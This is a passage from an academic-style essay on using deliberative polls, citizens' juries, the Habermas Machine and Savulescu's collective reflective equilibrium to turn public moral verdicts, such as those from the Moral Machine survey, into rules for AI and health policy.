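Technology companies have begun to use the method for decisions about their own products. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, held a forum on chatbots. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) compares 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States with a control group of 1,108. Majorities in all four countries were willing to let chatbots draw on a user's past conversations and behave in humanlike ways, as long as users knew about it. A year later, Meta and the lab held another forum, this one on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It had nearly 900 participants in five countries and a control group of 1,033, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025).

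In November 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum on AI agents with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, met on an online platform where software helps run the discussion. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy and needed the user's approval before completing an action. They were also happy for agents to adapt to local culture, but Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that they wanted agents to ask users about their norms rather than guess from location or language.

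Neither summary gives percentages for these views, so they show the direction of opinion but not how many people changed their minds. The answers are still more useful for writing a rule than a forced choice, because participants could attach conditions. For example, someone who says that an agent may move her money only if she approves the payment has begun to state a principle.

Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, has announced a 2026 forum with more companies. *Understanding AI Adoption*, the lab's page for a July 2026 symposium, lists only the 2025 forum among its past industry-wide events.

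The lab has also used the method on legislation. In October 2025 it consulted 202 people across the United States and 52 in Colorado about that state's AI law, which regulates algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as work, health care and housing. The control groups had 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado, according to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. Even with a perfect random sample, a result from 52 people could easily be off by 14 percentage points. A regulator could learn from such a group which arguments people find persuasive, but should be careful about claiming that its views represent the state's.

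### Juries on accuracy and explanation

A citizens' jury is like a deliberative poll but smaller. Its members hear witnesses over several days, discuss the evidence and then reach conclusions. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two British juries, in Manchester and Coventry, each with 18 members who met for five days in February 2019. The juries considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate.

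The organisers described three systems. System A was less accurate than a human expert but could fully explain its reasoning. System B was as accurate as an expert and could list the factors behind a decision, but not how they affected it. System C was more accurate than any expert but gave almost no explanation. Jurors chose a system for each of four tasks: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants and judging whether an offender was likely to reoffend.

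| Task | System A (full explanation) | System B (partial explanation) | System C (most accurate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors thought a correct diagnosis mattered far more than an explanation of how the system reached it. On kidney transplants, one group said, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." For job applicants and offenders, they thought an explanation would help people do better in future and help others detect biased decisions. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a general legal right to explanations might go against what citizens want, and recommend different rules for different fields. Britain's data protection regulator, which helped fund the study, used the results in its guidance to organisations.

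Jurors in both cities overwhelmingly preferred accuracy in the medical cases. The rest of the evidence is weaker. Manchester's jurors split evenly between the three systems for recruitment, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose System B, although both juries had the same materials and witnesses. The jurors were not a random sample, since the recruiters found most of them through advertisements on a job website and then matched them to the census. A patient waiting for a kidney gave evidence on transplants, but no rejected job applicant or former offender seems to have spoken about recruitment or criminal justice. If jurors had heard from someone whom a system had wrongly labelled dangerous, they might have cared more about accuracy in criminal justice, or cared about explanation even more than they did.

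The study also reports no vote on these choices before the jurors heard the evidence, so we can't tell how far the five days changed their minds. Some of the result might have appeared without any deliberation. In the survey reported in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, people read short definitions of interpretability and accuracy, then used a slider to trade one against the other. They put accuracy first. The jurors did the same in medicine but not in criminal justice, and without an earlier vote we can't tell whether deliberation explains the difference.

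### The Habermas Machine

Participants in a deliberative poll do not have to agree on anything. *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of whether a divided group could agree on a written statement drafted by a machine. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, called their system the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who based the legitimacy of rules on free and equal discussion.

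Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts several group statements from these opinions. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system selects one by applying a voting rule to the predicted rankings. The members, who never talk to each other directly, then rate the statement and write criticisms, and the system drafts a revised version in response.

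The experiments involved more than 5,000 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, although the mediators were not trained professionals. Groups were less divided at the end than at the beginning. The revised statements gave weight to dissenters' criticisms while still following the majority's position. Results were similar in an online citizens' assembly representative of the British population.

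A statement in words is closer to a principle than an average rating is. But the system looks for wording that the members will endorse, and vague wording is easy to endorse. Suppose half a group wants self-driving cars to favour children and the other half wants them to ignore age. Both might accept "cars should protect the vulnerable while respecting the equal worth of every life". An engineer couldn't program a car with that sentence, because it doesn't settle whether age should matter. The process also has no expert witnesses and no one to correct factual mistakes, so a group can agree on a statement that rests on a shared error.

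Some later work has moved back towards calculating what people would say. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), Jarrett and colleagues trained language models to stand in for individual participants in a process of this kind, for example by writing the criticisms they would have written. This would make it much cheaper to consult large numbers of people, but it would give up the main advantage of asking them, since the person whose view the model predicts may never have considered the draft. Tessler and several of his co-authors are more cautious in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, which discusses whether such a system could ease the trade-off Fishkin identified between mass participation, political equality and careful discussion.

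### Two principles for the same votes

Even a perfect deliberative poll would give the regulator only opinions about particular policies. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2024]* (2024) gives the chatbot forum's guiding question as "What principles should guide generative AI's engagement with users?" But participants in a deliberative poll rate proposals, and someone has to work out afterwards which principle, if any, the ratings support.

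One principle that fits the British juries' votes is that people should get an explanation when they can use it to do better next time. A rejected applicant can improve her skills, and an offender can work on whatever raised his predicted risk of reoffending. A patient who has been matched with a kidney has much less use for the reasons. A few jurors thought an explanation might help a stroke patient avoid another stroke, but ordinary medical advice could do that too.

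Another principle is that people should get an explanation when a decision judges their ability or character, so that they can dispute it. Shortlisting and predicting reoffending involve such judgments, while diagnosing a stroke and checking whether a kidney is suitable do not. This principle fits the votes just as well, and it has some support from jurors, who said they wanted people to be able to challenge unfair decisions.

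The two principles give different answers in cases that the jurors never considered:

| Decision | Explain if the person can do better next time | Explain if the decision judges the person |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | Accuracy first | Accuracy first |
| Kidney matching | Accuracy first | Accuracy first |
| Recruitment | Explanation matters | Explanation matters |
| Criminal justice | Explanation matters | Explanation matters |
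| Predicting who will develop diabetes in ten years | Explanation matters | Accuracy first |
| Deciding whether a retired teacher once falsified exam marks | Accuracy first | Explanation matters |

A regulator who wrote the first principle into law would deny the teacher an explanation of an accusation that could ruin her reputation. If the regulator chose the second, a patient might never learn which habits had put him at risk. The 36 jurors' votes give the regulator no reason to prefer either. If she followed van der Veer and colleagues' advice and wrote separate rules for each field, she would still have to decide which rule applies to a new kind of decision.

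The regulator could call another jury and ask about diabetes and the teacher. The answers might eliminate one of the principles, but other pairs of principles would fit the longer list of votes equally well. Or she could present both principles to the jurors and ask which they accept. This is closer to what Rawls had in mind. But jurors might accept a principle in general and reject what it implies about the teacher. She would then have to decide whether to trust their judgment about the principle or about the case, and another vote could produce the same conflict.

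### Who chooses the questions and the briefing

Participants in a deliberative poll answer questions that others have chosen. In America in One Room, the organisers based most of the topics on an earlier survey about the issues the public wanted the presidential candidates to discuss, and they took the proposals from candidates of both parties and other policymakers. This gave the public some indirect influence on the agenda. The companies behind the 2025 forum asked about products they were already developing. According to Meta, the guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. The lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In on the Future* similarly gives the aim as finding out "what an informed public would like AI technologies to do for them". Someone who thinks companies should not build such agents at all could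 say so in the discussion, but a questionnaire about safeguards would not record that view.

The same worry applies to the briefing. In Dallas, opinion on all five of the polarised immigration proposals became more sympathetic to immigrants and refugees, so a sceptic might suspect that the materials were slanted. It counts against a simple political bias that Democrats turned against several of their own party's most ambitious economic proposals. Over 90% of participants, including over 90% of Republicans, also strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. Participants could report a pushy moderator this way, but they would be unlikely to notice that the briefing had left out an argument they had never heard.

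Publishing the materials and letting opponents help write them would solve much of this, and the organisers in Dallas and in Britain did one or both. Balance is harder to define when the question is moral. With 47 proposals from American politics, the organisers could ask each party's experts for their best arguments. If a regulator held a deliberative poll on whether self-driving cars should favour executives over homeless people, she would have to decide whether the case for executives deserved equal time. If she left it out, she would be screening the verdict before anyone had deliberated, but if she included it, she would be presenting contempt for poor people as a respectable option, unless she allowed only the better arguments, such as the one about other people's jobs.

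The expert panels would also have less to contribute. An engineer can say how often a car faces such a choice and how reliably it can estimate a pedestrian's age. No one has comparable authority on whether age should count. Philosophers could explain the fair innings argument and the objections to it, but participants would have to judge the arguments for themselves.

### People who were not in the room

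Suppose that a random sample deliberates fairly and then supports a rule that most of the public still opposes. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that the rest of the public has no reason to defer to the sample. Before deliberating, its members resemble the public and can claim to speak for it. As they change their minds, they resemble the public less. A government that adopted their conclusions only because the sample reached them would be asking citizens to obey a rule based on views that they do not hold and did not help to form.

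Fishkin answers that the sample shows what the whole public would think under good conditions. This is a reasonable inference about the public's overall opinion if the random sample is large enough and there is a suitable control group. But to apply the result to the country, the researcher must still estimate everyone else's answers from those of several hundred people, which is the calculation the poll was meant to avoid. She has better evidence for her estimate than Althaus had, because she has seen similar people learn the facts and respond. She still can't tell a particular woman in Ohio that she would have changed her mind, since many participants didn't.

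The result can be worth taking seriously without binding anyone. Twelve jurors can decide a case for a whole community, but the law gives them that power and they must apply rules the community has already made. A deliberative poll on a new question usually has no such authority. It can offer outsiders the reasons that participants found persuasive. If Republicans in Dallas changed their minds about refugees because of a fact they hadn't known, the woman in Ohio can check that fact, but she learns much less about refugees if they changed their minds because they had come to like the Democrats at their table. Organisers who want the public to take a result seriously therefore need to publish the arguments that persuaded participants as well as the percentages.

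The people who don't take part in deliberating about a crash rule include those it would put at risk. An elderly pedestrian might learn that 500 strangers spent a weekend deliberating and that most of them now think a car should spare a child before him. He could reasonably take this as a sign that their argument deserves his attention, but not as his own consent to the rule.

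## Keeping the verdicts that ethical theories support

The elderly pedestrian might find a crash rule easier to accept if its supporters could defend it from several moral starting points, including his own. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) describe a method based on this hope in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*. They suggest that policymakers keep the public verdicts that survive screening and fit several ethical theories, and drop popular verdicts that the theories reject.

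Savulescu and colleagues want public verdicts in the process for two reasons. An intuition that people in many cultures share, and that nobody has traced to a bias, gives some support to the moral view behind it. And in a democracy, public support counts in favour of a policy, though other reasons can outweigh it. But a strong public preference is not enough to justify a policy. In the Moral Machine's Southern cluster, the preference for people of higher status was nearly as strong as the preference for the young, so a regulator there who adopted the strongest preferences might have to favour people of higher status. Savulescu and colleagues also reject letting owners program their own cars, because most would protect themselves and their families, which could leave everyone worse off.

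### From survey to policy

Policymakers who use CREP collect verdicts from surveys, focus groups and citizens' juries and screen them for reliability, discarding those that change with question order, wording or the respondent's mood. They also check that respondents understood the cases and had time to think, and that the sample reflects the whole population. Savulescu and colleagues argue that such screening need not presuppose an answer to the moral question under study, because a verdict that changes with the wording is inconsistent whatever one's moral views. Policymakers can also rely on moral claims that nobody seriously disputes, such as that skin colour has no bearing on whose life to save.

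Savulescu and colleagues would also use people's behavior to correct their stated views. In one survey, fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do so. A woman who would continue the pregnancy anyway has less reason to seek a diagnosis, so the two figures probably describe different groups, which weakens the comparison.

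Behaviour can also be a poor guide to moral belief. People approve of cars that would sacrifice their passengers, but are reluctant to buy them. Savulescu and colleagues want governments to encourage or even force people to accept the more ethical car, so in this case they trust people's stated views over their likely purchases. If actions counted for more than words, the regulator would have to favour cars that protect their passengers.

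Policymakers next compare the remaining verdicts with ethical theories, professional guidelines and "mid-level" principles, which are rules that people can accept for different theoretical reasons. They could use the theories that citizens implicitly hold, which would make the policy more legitimate, or the ones that philosophers still take seriously after decades of criticism, which would make it better justified. Savulescu and colleagues prefer the philosophers' theories, but warn against giving much weight to any that bear no relation to public views. The comparison has four possible results:

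- If neither the public nor most reasonable theories support a policy, policymakers drop it.
- If the public supports a verdict but most reasonable theories reject it, they drop it too.
- If the public and several theories support a verdict, it has a strong claim to become policy.
- If a popular verdict divides the theories, Savulescu and colleagues have no "ready recipe". A policy based on it may be legitimate but only partly justified. Policymakers can give more weight to the theories that better reflect public opinion.

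People have to interpret both the verdicts and the theories, so CREP includes two rounds of deliberation. Citizens first discuss the issue, for instance in a jury, which can bring out the reasons behind their verdicts. Policymakers then deliberate with ethicists, lawyers, scientists and people whom the policy would affect. They are supposed to represent the public rather than rely on their own intuitions. Their recommendation goes through the ordinary democratic process.

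CREP differs most from Rawls's method in how it handles conflicts between verdicts and theories. Rawls lets verdicts and principles correct each other, but in CREP the theories stay fixed, there are only a few rounds, and the aim is a policy for one technology. If the public wants cars to save more people and a Kantian theory forbids it, the regulator only has to note that the verdict conflicts with one theory, without deciding whether Kant was wrong. She avoids a dispute that philosophers have not settled in centuries, but this also means that no verdict, however firm, can count against a theory.

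### Applying CREP to the Moral Machine

Savulescu and colleagues illustrate the method with the preferences for saving more people, younger people and women. They add a preference for saving people without disabilities, which the Moral Machine did not test. They think the survey data pass the screening. The Moral Machine's users were unrepresentative, but no preference changed direction with age, education, gender, income, politics or religion. They conclude that the answers are close enough to considered judgments to be worth comparing with three theories.

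On their Kantian view, human dignity requires treating everyone equally and not sacrificing some people's rights for the good of others. They cite Germany's ban on personal distinctions as an example. A utilitarian chooses whatever produces the most total well-being. A contractualist asks which rule people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be in the crash.

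The veil of ignorance gives an argument for saving more people. Suppose a car must kill either one person or five, and you are equally likely to be any of the six. Your chance of survival is 5/6 if the car always saves the five and 1/2 if it tosses a coin, so you would choose the rule of saving the five.

| Factor | Kantian view | Utilitarian view | Contractualist view | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
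| Number of people | Toss a coin, on a strict reading | Save more | Save more | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Sex | Ignore it | Ignore it, unless it affects well-being | Ignore it | Reject the preference for women |
| Age | Ignore it | Favour the young | Probably favour the young if the gap is large | Unsettled |
| Disability | Ignore it | Depends on how it affects well-being | May matter if very severe | Unsettled |

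The agreement on sex is less secure than it appears in the table. If utilitarians and contractualists favour the young because they have more years ahead, they also have a reason to favour women, who live longer on average. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that only large differences in age should count, so a car might spare a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old but choose at random between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old. On that view, the average gap in life expectancy between men and women would be too small to matter. But a simple utilitarian counts every year, so the threshold needs a different justification.

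The Kantian answer on numbers also depends on how one interprets Kant. Many philosophers who reject utilitarianism would still save five people rather than one, and even the German commission allowed programming that reduces the number of injuries. Savulescu and colleagues accept that theirs is not the only way to apply Kantian ideas. If the regulator chose a more permissive version, all three theories would agree with the public.

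### The Intensive Care Lifeboat

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek defended tossing a coin when a rescuer can reach either one person or five others, because it gives each of the six an equal chance. Arora, Savulescu and colleagues (2016), in *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, put a choice of this kind to the public at the end of a survey about newborn babies. Using the study's data file, Savulescu and colleagues report that 107 of 109 people would send a lifeboat to the five and only 2 would toss a coin. The published article gives 88 of 90 for saving the five, also with 2 choosing the coin.

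The main part of the survey described two critically ill babies and one intensive care bed. Respondents could admit the baby with the better outlook, admit the other baby or toss a coin. Of the respondents, 93% admitted the baby with the better chance of survival when the chances were 60% and 20%, but only 52.7% did when they were 51% and 49%. Two thirds tossed a coin when one baby would live for 41 years and the other for 40. Most respondents therefore wanted to do more good when the difference was large, but many were willing to ignore a small one.

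The coin option makes this study a useful check on the Moral Machine, whose users had no such option. But the respondents were paid volunteers from an online crowdsourcing site, and 87% were American. Arora and colleagues warn that the respondents may have given quick answers that they would change with more thought. Earlier surveys had found the public more egalitarian. For example, when Norwegians and Americans divided extra health funding between two illnesses, they favoured the more severe one even if treatment would help those patients less. People may be readier to maximise benefits when choosing between two individuals than when setting a budget, and a crash rule resembles both kinds of decision in some ways.

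### Is the preference about disability a prejudice?

When one baby would have a moderate disability and the other a severe one, 80% of respondents also admitted the baby with the less severe disability, and 16% tossed a coin. Savulescu and colleagues say that people favoured the baby without a disability even when the other baby's disability was mild.

One result makes this preference look suspicious. More people chose to toss a coin as the gap in survival, life expectancy or cost narrowed, but Arora and colleagues found no significant change for disability. If respondents were estimating how much worse a baby's life would be, more of them should have chosen the coin when the difference in disability was small. The result could reflect a general aversion to disability, but the sample of 109 may have been too small to detect a real change, and the researchers did not ask for reasons.

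CREP's screening cannot easily settle this. Policymakers may discard a verdict by appealing to moral claims that nobody seriously disputes, but people do dispute whether disability makes a life worse. Some regard it as a mere difference, which would make the preference a prejudice like sexism. Others think some disabilities would be a disadvantage even in a society without prejudice.

The theories also do not settle whether disability should affect who is saved. A utilitarian needs to know how disabilities affect well-being. The public and many doctors assume the effect is large, but Savulescu and colleagues cite evidence that people are poor at predicting how they would feel if disabled, and that disabled people often report high life satisfaction. A contractualist might toss a coin between a blind person and a sighted one, but would surely prefer to save someone who can think and feel over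 someone who is permanently unconscious.

In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, Savulescu (2025) sees a strong case for giving equal consideration to people who are blind, deaf or paralysed, but none for giving it to people who are permanently unconscious. He puts many other disabilities in a "grey zone". In the United States, for example, major children's heart centres listed only 26 patients with Down syndrome for transplants between 1992 and 2020, and those patients did about as well as other children.

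This history also shows why existing practice is weak evidence. Savulescu and colleagues mention that doctors do not offer heart transplants to infants with trisomy 18, a genetic condition more severe than Down syndrome, partly because organs are scarce. They treat this as a sign that profound impairment may be relevant. But into the 1990s, some doctors thought children with Down syndrome should not even have ordinary heart surgery, which almost everyone now regards as discrimination. A regulator who consulted medical practice then would have found support for that discrimination.

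### Should the Moral Machine data have passed?

Awad and colleagues found larger effects among users who opened the descriptions than among those who saw only pictures. Savulescu and colleagues dismiss framing effects partly because they mistakenly believe the two groups answered alike. The forced choice, which both formats shared, matters more than the difference between them. When Bigman and Gray let people treat both parties equally, most did so for gender, age and status.

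A car can ignore gender, so a survey meant to guide its programming should let people choose that option. This holds even if, as a defender of CREP could say, the extra option changes the question and the different answers therefore don't show that people are inconsistent. If policymakers require a preference to persist when the option is added, they can rule out the preference for women without consulting an ethical theory. The preference for saving more people meets this requirement, since it remained strong in Bigman and Gray's study and in the lifeboat question.

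Stricter screening would therefore agree with the three theories on sex and numbers. This agreement is reassuring, but it also means the theories contribute less than the illustration suggests. On age, the majority verdict changes with the wording of the equal option, so the regulator does not know which public verdict to compare with the theories.

### What agreement among theories proves

A regulator can change the result by changing the list of theories. Savulescu and colleagues describe strict egalitarians who, like Taurek, would toss a coin to decide whether to save one person or five. If the regulator consulted strict egalitarianism instead of contractualism, two of her three theories would reject saving more people. She could also split utilitarianism into several versions and count each one. Savulescu admits that a complete exercise would need more than three theories, but with a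 longer list she would still have to decide how to count them.

Agreement is also better evidence when the theories reach it independently. Suppose that each of two theories answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and that before consulting them both answers seem equally likely. If their errors are independent, the probability that an answer they agree on is right is:

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.84

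If one theory always copies the other, their agreement adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.7.

Utilitarianism and this version of contractualism are nearly equivalent. Someone behind the veil who wants the best chance of survival, and is equally likely to be anyone, will choose the rule that saves the most lives. Harsanyi defended utilitarianism with similar reasoning in the 1950s. Savulescu and colleagues note that people asked to reason from behind a veil often give utilitarian answers. Arora and colleagues found this too. When they asked respondents to choose a policy without knowing which baby would be their own, 89% favoured the baby with the better chance of survival, which was not significantly different from the 93% in the ordinary version. This helps to predict what people would choose, but it also suggests that the two theories should not count as independent sources of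 support for a verdict.

Contractualists who reason differently can reach other answers. Rawls thought people behind the veil would be cautious and protect whoever ended up worst off. Harris argued they would want to reduce their risk of dying at the moment of choice, and would therefore accept a lottery between patients. Such versions of contractualism would be more independent of utilitarianism, but they might no longer agree with it.

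The theories are not fully independent of public verdicts either, since philosophers judge a theory partly by what it implies about cases. When a surviving theory favors saving more people, philosophers may have accepted it partly because of the same intuition that the survey recorded.

Savulescu and colleagues also argue that a policy supported by several theories has what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, because more people can endorse it. But *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies* explains that Rawls meant agreement among citizens, who each accept a shared idea of justice as part of their own moral outlook. Few citizens are Kantians or utilitarians. The pedestrian may hold a religious view that none of the three theories represents, and the theories' agreement would then not give him a reason he could accept.

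### Ventilators and the problem of divided theories

Savulescu later applied this approach to the shortage of ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the procedure he designed with Dominic Wilkinson, hospitals must first consider how much a ventilator would raise each patient's chance of survival and how long the patient would need it. In his examples, every patient would die without a ventilator. Treating ten patients who each have an 80% chance of survival would save about eight, compared with about two if each had a 20% chance. A ventilator that one patient would need for six weeks could instead treat three patients for two weeks each. If there were still too few ventilators, hospitals could use a lottery or consider other factors, such as age, quality of life, responsibility for illness or value to society.

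The procedure makes the order of values clear, so critics can see which value they want to change. Savulescu calls this "algorithmic bioethics". But the procedure does not fully test CREP. Savulescu and Wilkinson made saving the most lives compulsory because it was the strongest relevant preference in the Moral Machine and seemed the least controversial. He says they surveyed public opinion extensively but did not try to make public values and ethical theories cohere. The optional step about value to society could also readmit something like the preference for executives, which his earlier illustration of CREP left out.

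Savulescu's discussion of age shows that CREP is hard to apply when theories disagree. Suppose doctors can save either a 35-year-old or a 50-year-old, and each would live another 20 years. A utilitarian has no reason to prefer either. Harris's version of the fair innings argument treats everyone below a threshold of about 70 equally, so it doesn't favour the younger patient. But the public strongly favoured the younger patient in Savulescu's survey. Savulescu suggests that desert could justify this, since the younger person has had less of a good life and so deserves more.

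That may be a good reason, but he introduced it after the other theories had failed to support the public's view. He also discusses arguments that death is worst for a person who has invested heavily in unfinished plans. Such arguments might put someone in their thirties ahead of both a baby and a pensioner. With enough principles, a policymaker could find support for almost any verdict about age. She could guard against this by publishing her list of theories before she sees the survey results and explaining any later additions.

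Savulescu now says that when theories and intuitions conflict, one should sometimes modify the theories and sometimes the intuitions, but he concedes that it is "not exactly clear how we decide which to modify". The 2021 version of CREP avoided this problem by keeping the theories fixed. If policymakers can revise both, they can use a verdict to discover that a theory is wrong, but they can also protect whichever side they favored at the start.

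### CREP or a referendum

In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu (2026) argue that CREP can give a policy a stronger kind of legitimacy than a referendum can, although a regulator might prefer a public vote if experts have this much discretion. They use the example of whether health services should consider patients' responsibility for their illnesses when resources are scarce.

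A referendum on this question would produce only a yes or a no. Someone might want responsibility to count against a person who refused help to stop smoking, but not against someone who became addicted as a child. They might accept responsibility as a reason to charge patients more, but not to let them die. Surveys, focus groups and juries can record these conditions and the reasons behind them. Tsiakiri and colleagues think a policy is more legitimate when it reflects such detailed views, after screening for prejudice, than when it only follows a majority vote.

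Savulescu and colleagues are right that a vote can conceal what people want. But in a referendum, every voter knows that their vote counted and anyone can check the total, which better surveys do not offer. In CREP, officials decide which views are biased and how to combine the rest, so a citizen whose view they discard may reasonably feel less ownership of the policy. CREP seems better suited to drafting a detailed proposal than to authorising it. A legislature or a referendum could still accept or reject the proposal, and Savulescu and colleagues also leave the final decision to the democratic process.

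### Letting verdicts change the principles

Gustavsson and Lindblom (2023), in *Justification of principles for healthcare priority setting*, propose a four-step model of reflective equilibrium for health care in which both judgments and principles can be revised. Researchers first identify people's judgments and filter out those that seem to rest on prejudice, self-interest or ignorance. Next, they formulate principles that would explain the remaining judgments. They then work back and forth between the two, changing whichever seems less defensible. Finally, they look for principles that people across society can accept and continue to support. A health service needs this support because its patients pay for it through taxes and its staff have to apply its rules.

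Surveys can contribute at each step, including the choice between principles. Gustavsson and Lindblom give an example from the philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve. Jack has an equal chance of developing a slight impairment or a very severe one. He can take a drug now for one or the other, but not both. The drug for the slight impairment would cure it completely, while the drug for the very severe impairment would only reduce it to a severe one. In the studies that Otsuka and Voorhoeve cite, people were indifferent between the two drugs.

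Now suppose that half of a group will develop the slight impairment and the other half the very severe one, and that there are drugs for only one half. Most people want to help those who would be very severely impaired. Prioritarianism, which holds that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, explains this verdict, but it should also favour the drug for the very severe impairment in Jack's case. An egalitarian can explain both verdicts, because she cares whether some people are worse off than others, and Jack's case involves only one person.

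A prioritarian could reply that people are wrong to be indifferent about Jack. The verdicts do not settle the dispute, but they do identify what she has to explain. In CREP as Savulescu and colleagues first described it, the verdicts could show only that one theory fits public opinion better than another.

Gustavsson and Lindblom also criticise Savulescu and colleagues for treating moral theory and public values as two separate sources of justification. In their own model, both enter a single process, which provides whatever justification a principle has. This would avoid some double counting. Similarly, they argue against using public opinion to break a tie between two policies, because public values should already have influenced the reasoning that led to the tie. They add that if democracy matters, it is odd to give it a role only when no other reason settles the matter. Both objections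 bear on CREP's advice to give public preferences more weight when theories conflict. A regulator could answer the second by saying that a tie is the case in which the public's wishes can decide without overriding a better argument.

### Why outsiders might judge cases better

In *Reflective equilibrium*, Baderin (2017) argues that the public should supply verdicts about cases, while philosophers supply the principles and reconcile the two. Like Rawls, she wants verdicts that do not already depend on the principles they test. A philosopher who has spent years defending utilitarianism may see its answer as soon as she reads a case, and may have a professional stake in accepting it. Most members of the public have no such commitment. Baderin compares them to independent coders, whom scientists use to classify observations because the coders don't know which result the experimenter wants.

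She is less confident about asking the public for principles, since people often have no settled principle or hold one that conflicts with their verdicts. In one study, people denied, as a general principle, that anyone deserves extra rewards for talents they have by luck. But when they read about specific people who performed better because of natural talent, they tended to say the more talented ones deserved more.

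| | CREP (2021) | Gustavsson and Lindblom | Baderin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the cases | The public, with some expert input | The public and philosophers | The public |
| Where principles come from | Mainly established ethical theories | Ethical theory and public values | Philosophers |
| Can verdicts change a principle? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Aim | A justified and legitimate policy | Justified principles for health care | Moral truth |

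The Moral Machine's users have an advantage under Baderin's argument, since few of them can have been defending a theory. But users with no theory to defend can still be careless or prejudiced, so their verdicts may not count as considered judgments. Baderin would therefore also control the conditions in which people answer and exclude those who misunderstand the case. The argument also suggests a safeguard for CREP: the people who screen the verdicts should not know how each one would affect the theories, or they may be quicker to find bias in the answers they dislike.

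In her partial answer to the question of what to modify, the philosopher starts from the majority's verdict but gives it less weight the more people disagree, especially when it conflicts with a plausible principle. The near-unanimous choice to save five people would count heavily against Taurek's proposal to flip a coin. The public's verdict on age would count for much less, so a regulator with a good argument for ignoring age, or for favouring the young, could reasonably follow that argument instead.

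## Whether information, reflection and discussion improve moral verdicts

Baderin wants to control the conditions in which people judge cases, CREP checks that they had time to think, and a deliberative poll gives them a weekend of briefings and discussion. These proposals all assume that people judge moral questions better with more information, more time or more discussion. Psychologists have tested parts of that assumption, and thinking by oneself has done worse in their experiments than most philosophers would have guessed.

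### Signs of a better verdict

Researchers have no list of right answers to check a verdict about a crash against, so they look for signs that people are judging well. Knowledge is the easiest sign to measure, but a person who knows every relevant fact may still favour executives out of snobbery.

Researchers also check whether a verdict depends on wording or question order. If someone approves of an act when she reads about it first and condemns it when she reads about it second, at least one of her verdicts is mistaken. A treatment that removed such effects would remove some errors, but it would not remove a prejudice that persists however the question is worded, such as a bias in favour of executives.

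Stability over time matters for a similar reason. A regulator who gets opposite answers on Monday and Thursday doesn't know which to use. Yet people can hold a prejudice all their lives, and the verdicts of someone who has just heard a good argument ought to be less stable than those of someone who ignored it.

People who start on opposite sides may also end up closer together. This is stronger evidence that their verdicts have improved if they reasoned independently, because their starting points can't explain the agreement. In a group discussion, the quieter people may have given way. Even whole societies have agreed on things that were wrong, such as slavery.

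All of these signs are more useful for identifying bad verdicts than for confirming good ones. If a verdict changes with the order of the questions, it is unreliable whatever the truth about ethics. But passing every test doesn't show that a verdict is right, because well-informed people can hold a prejudice steadily and share it with their neighbours.

### Giving people the facts

In 1976, Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar tested Justice Marshall's claim that informed Americans would reject the death penalty. They studied 181 residents of Amherst, Massachusetts, some of whom read about how the penalty worked in practice. Support fell among the readers but, as Marshall had feared, it fell less among those who wanted retribution. Robert Bohm and colleagues later followed students who took a university course on the subject. The students turned against the death penalty during the course, but two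 or three years later their opinions had mostly returned to what they had been before.

Learning facts seems to change mainly the moral verdicts that depended on factual beliefs. If someone supports execution because he thinks it deters murder, and changes his verdict when he learns that the evidence for this is weak, his new verdict fits his own reason better than the old one did. This is about as clear an improvement as this research can show, and we can recognise it without deciding whether execution is wrong.

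### Thinking alone

Most Moral Machine users probably answered within seconds, and they might have answered differently after more thought. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, tried to make people more reflective by giving them puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think at first that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People who have just noticed themselves making a mistake like this may be slower to trust their first reaction to a moral dilemma.

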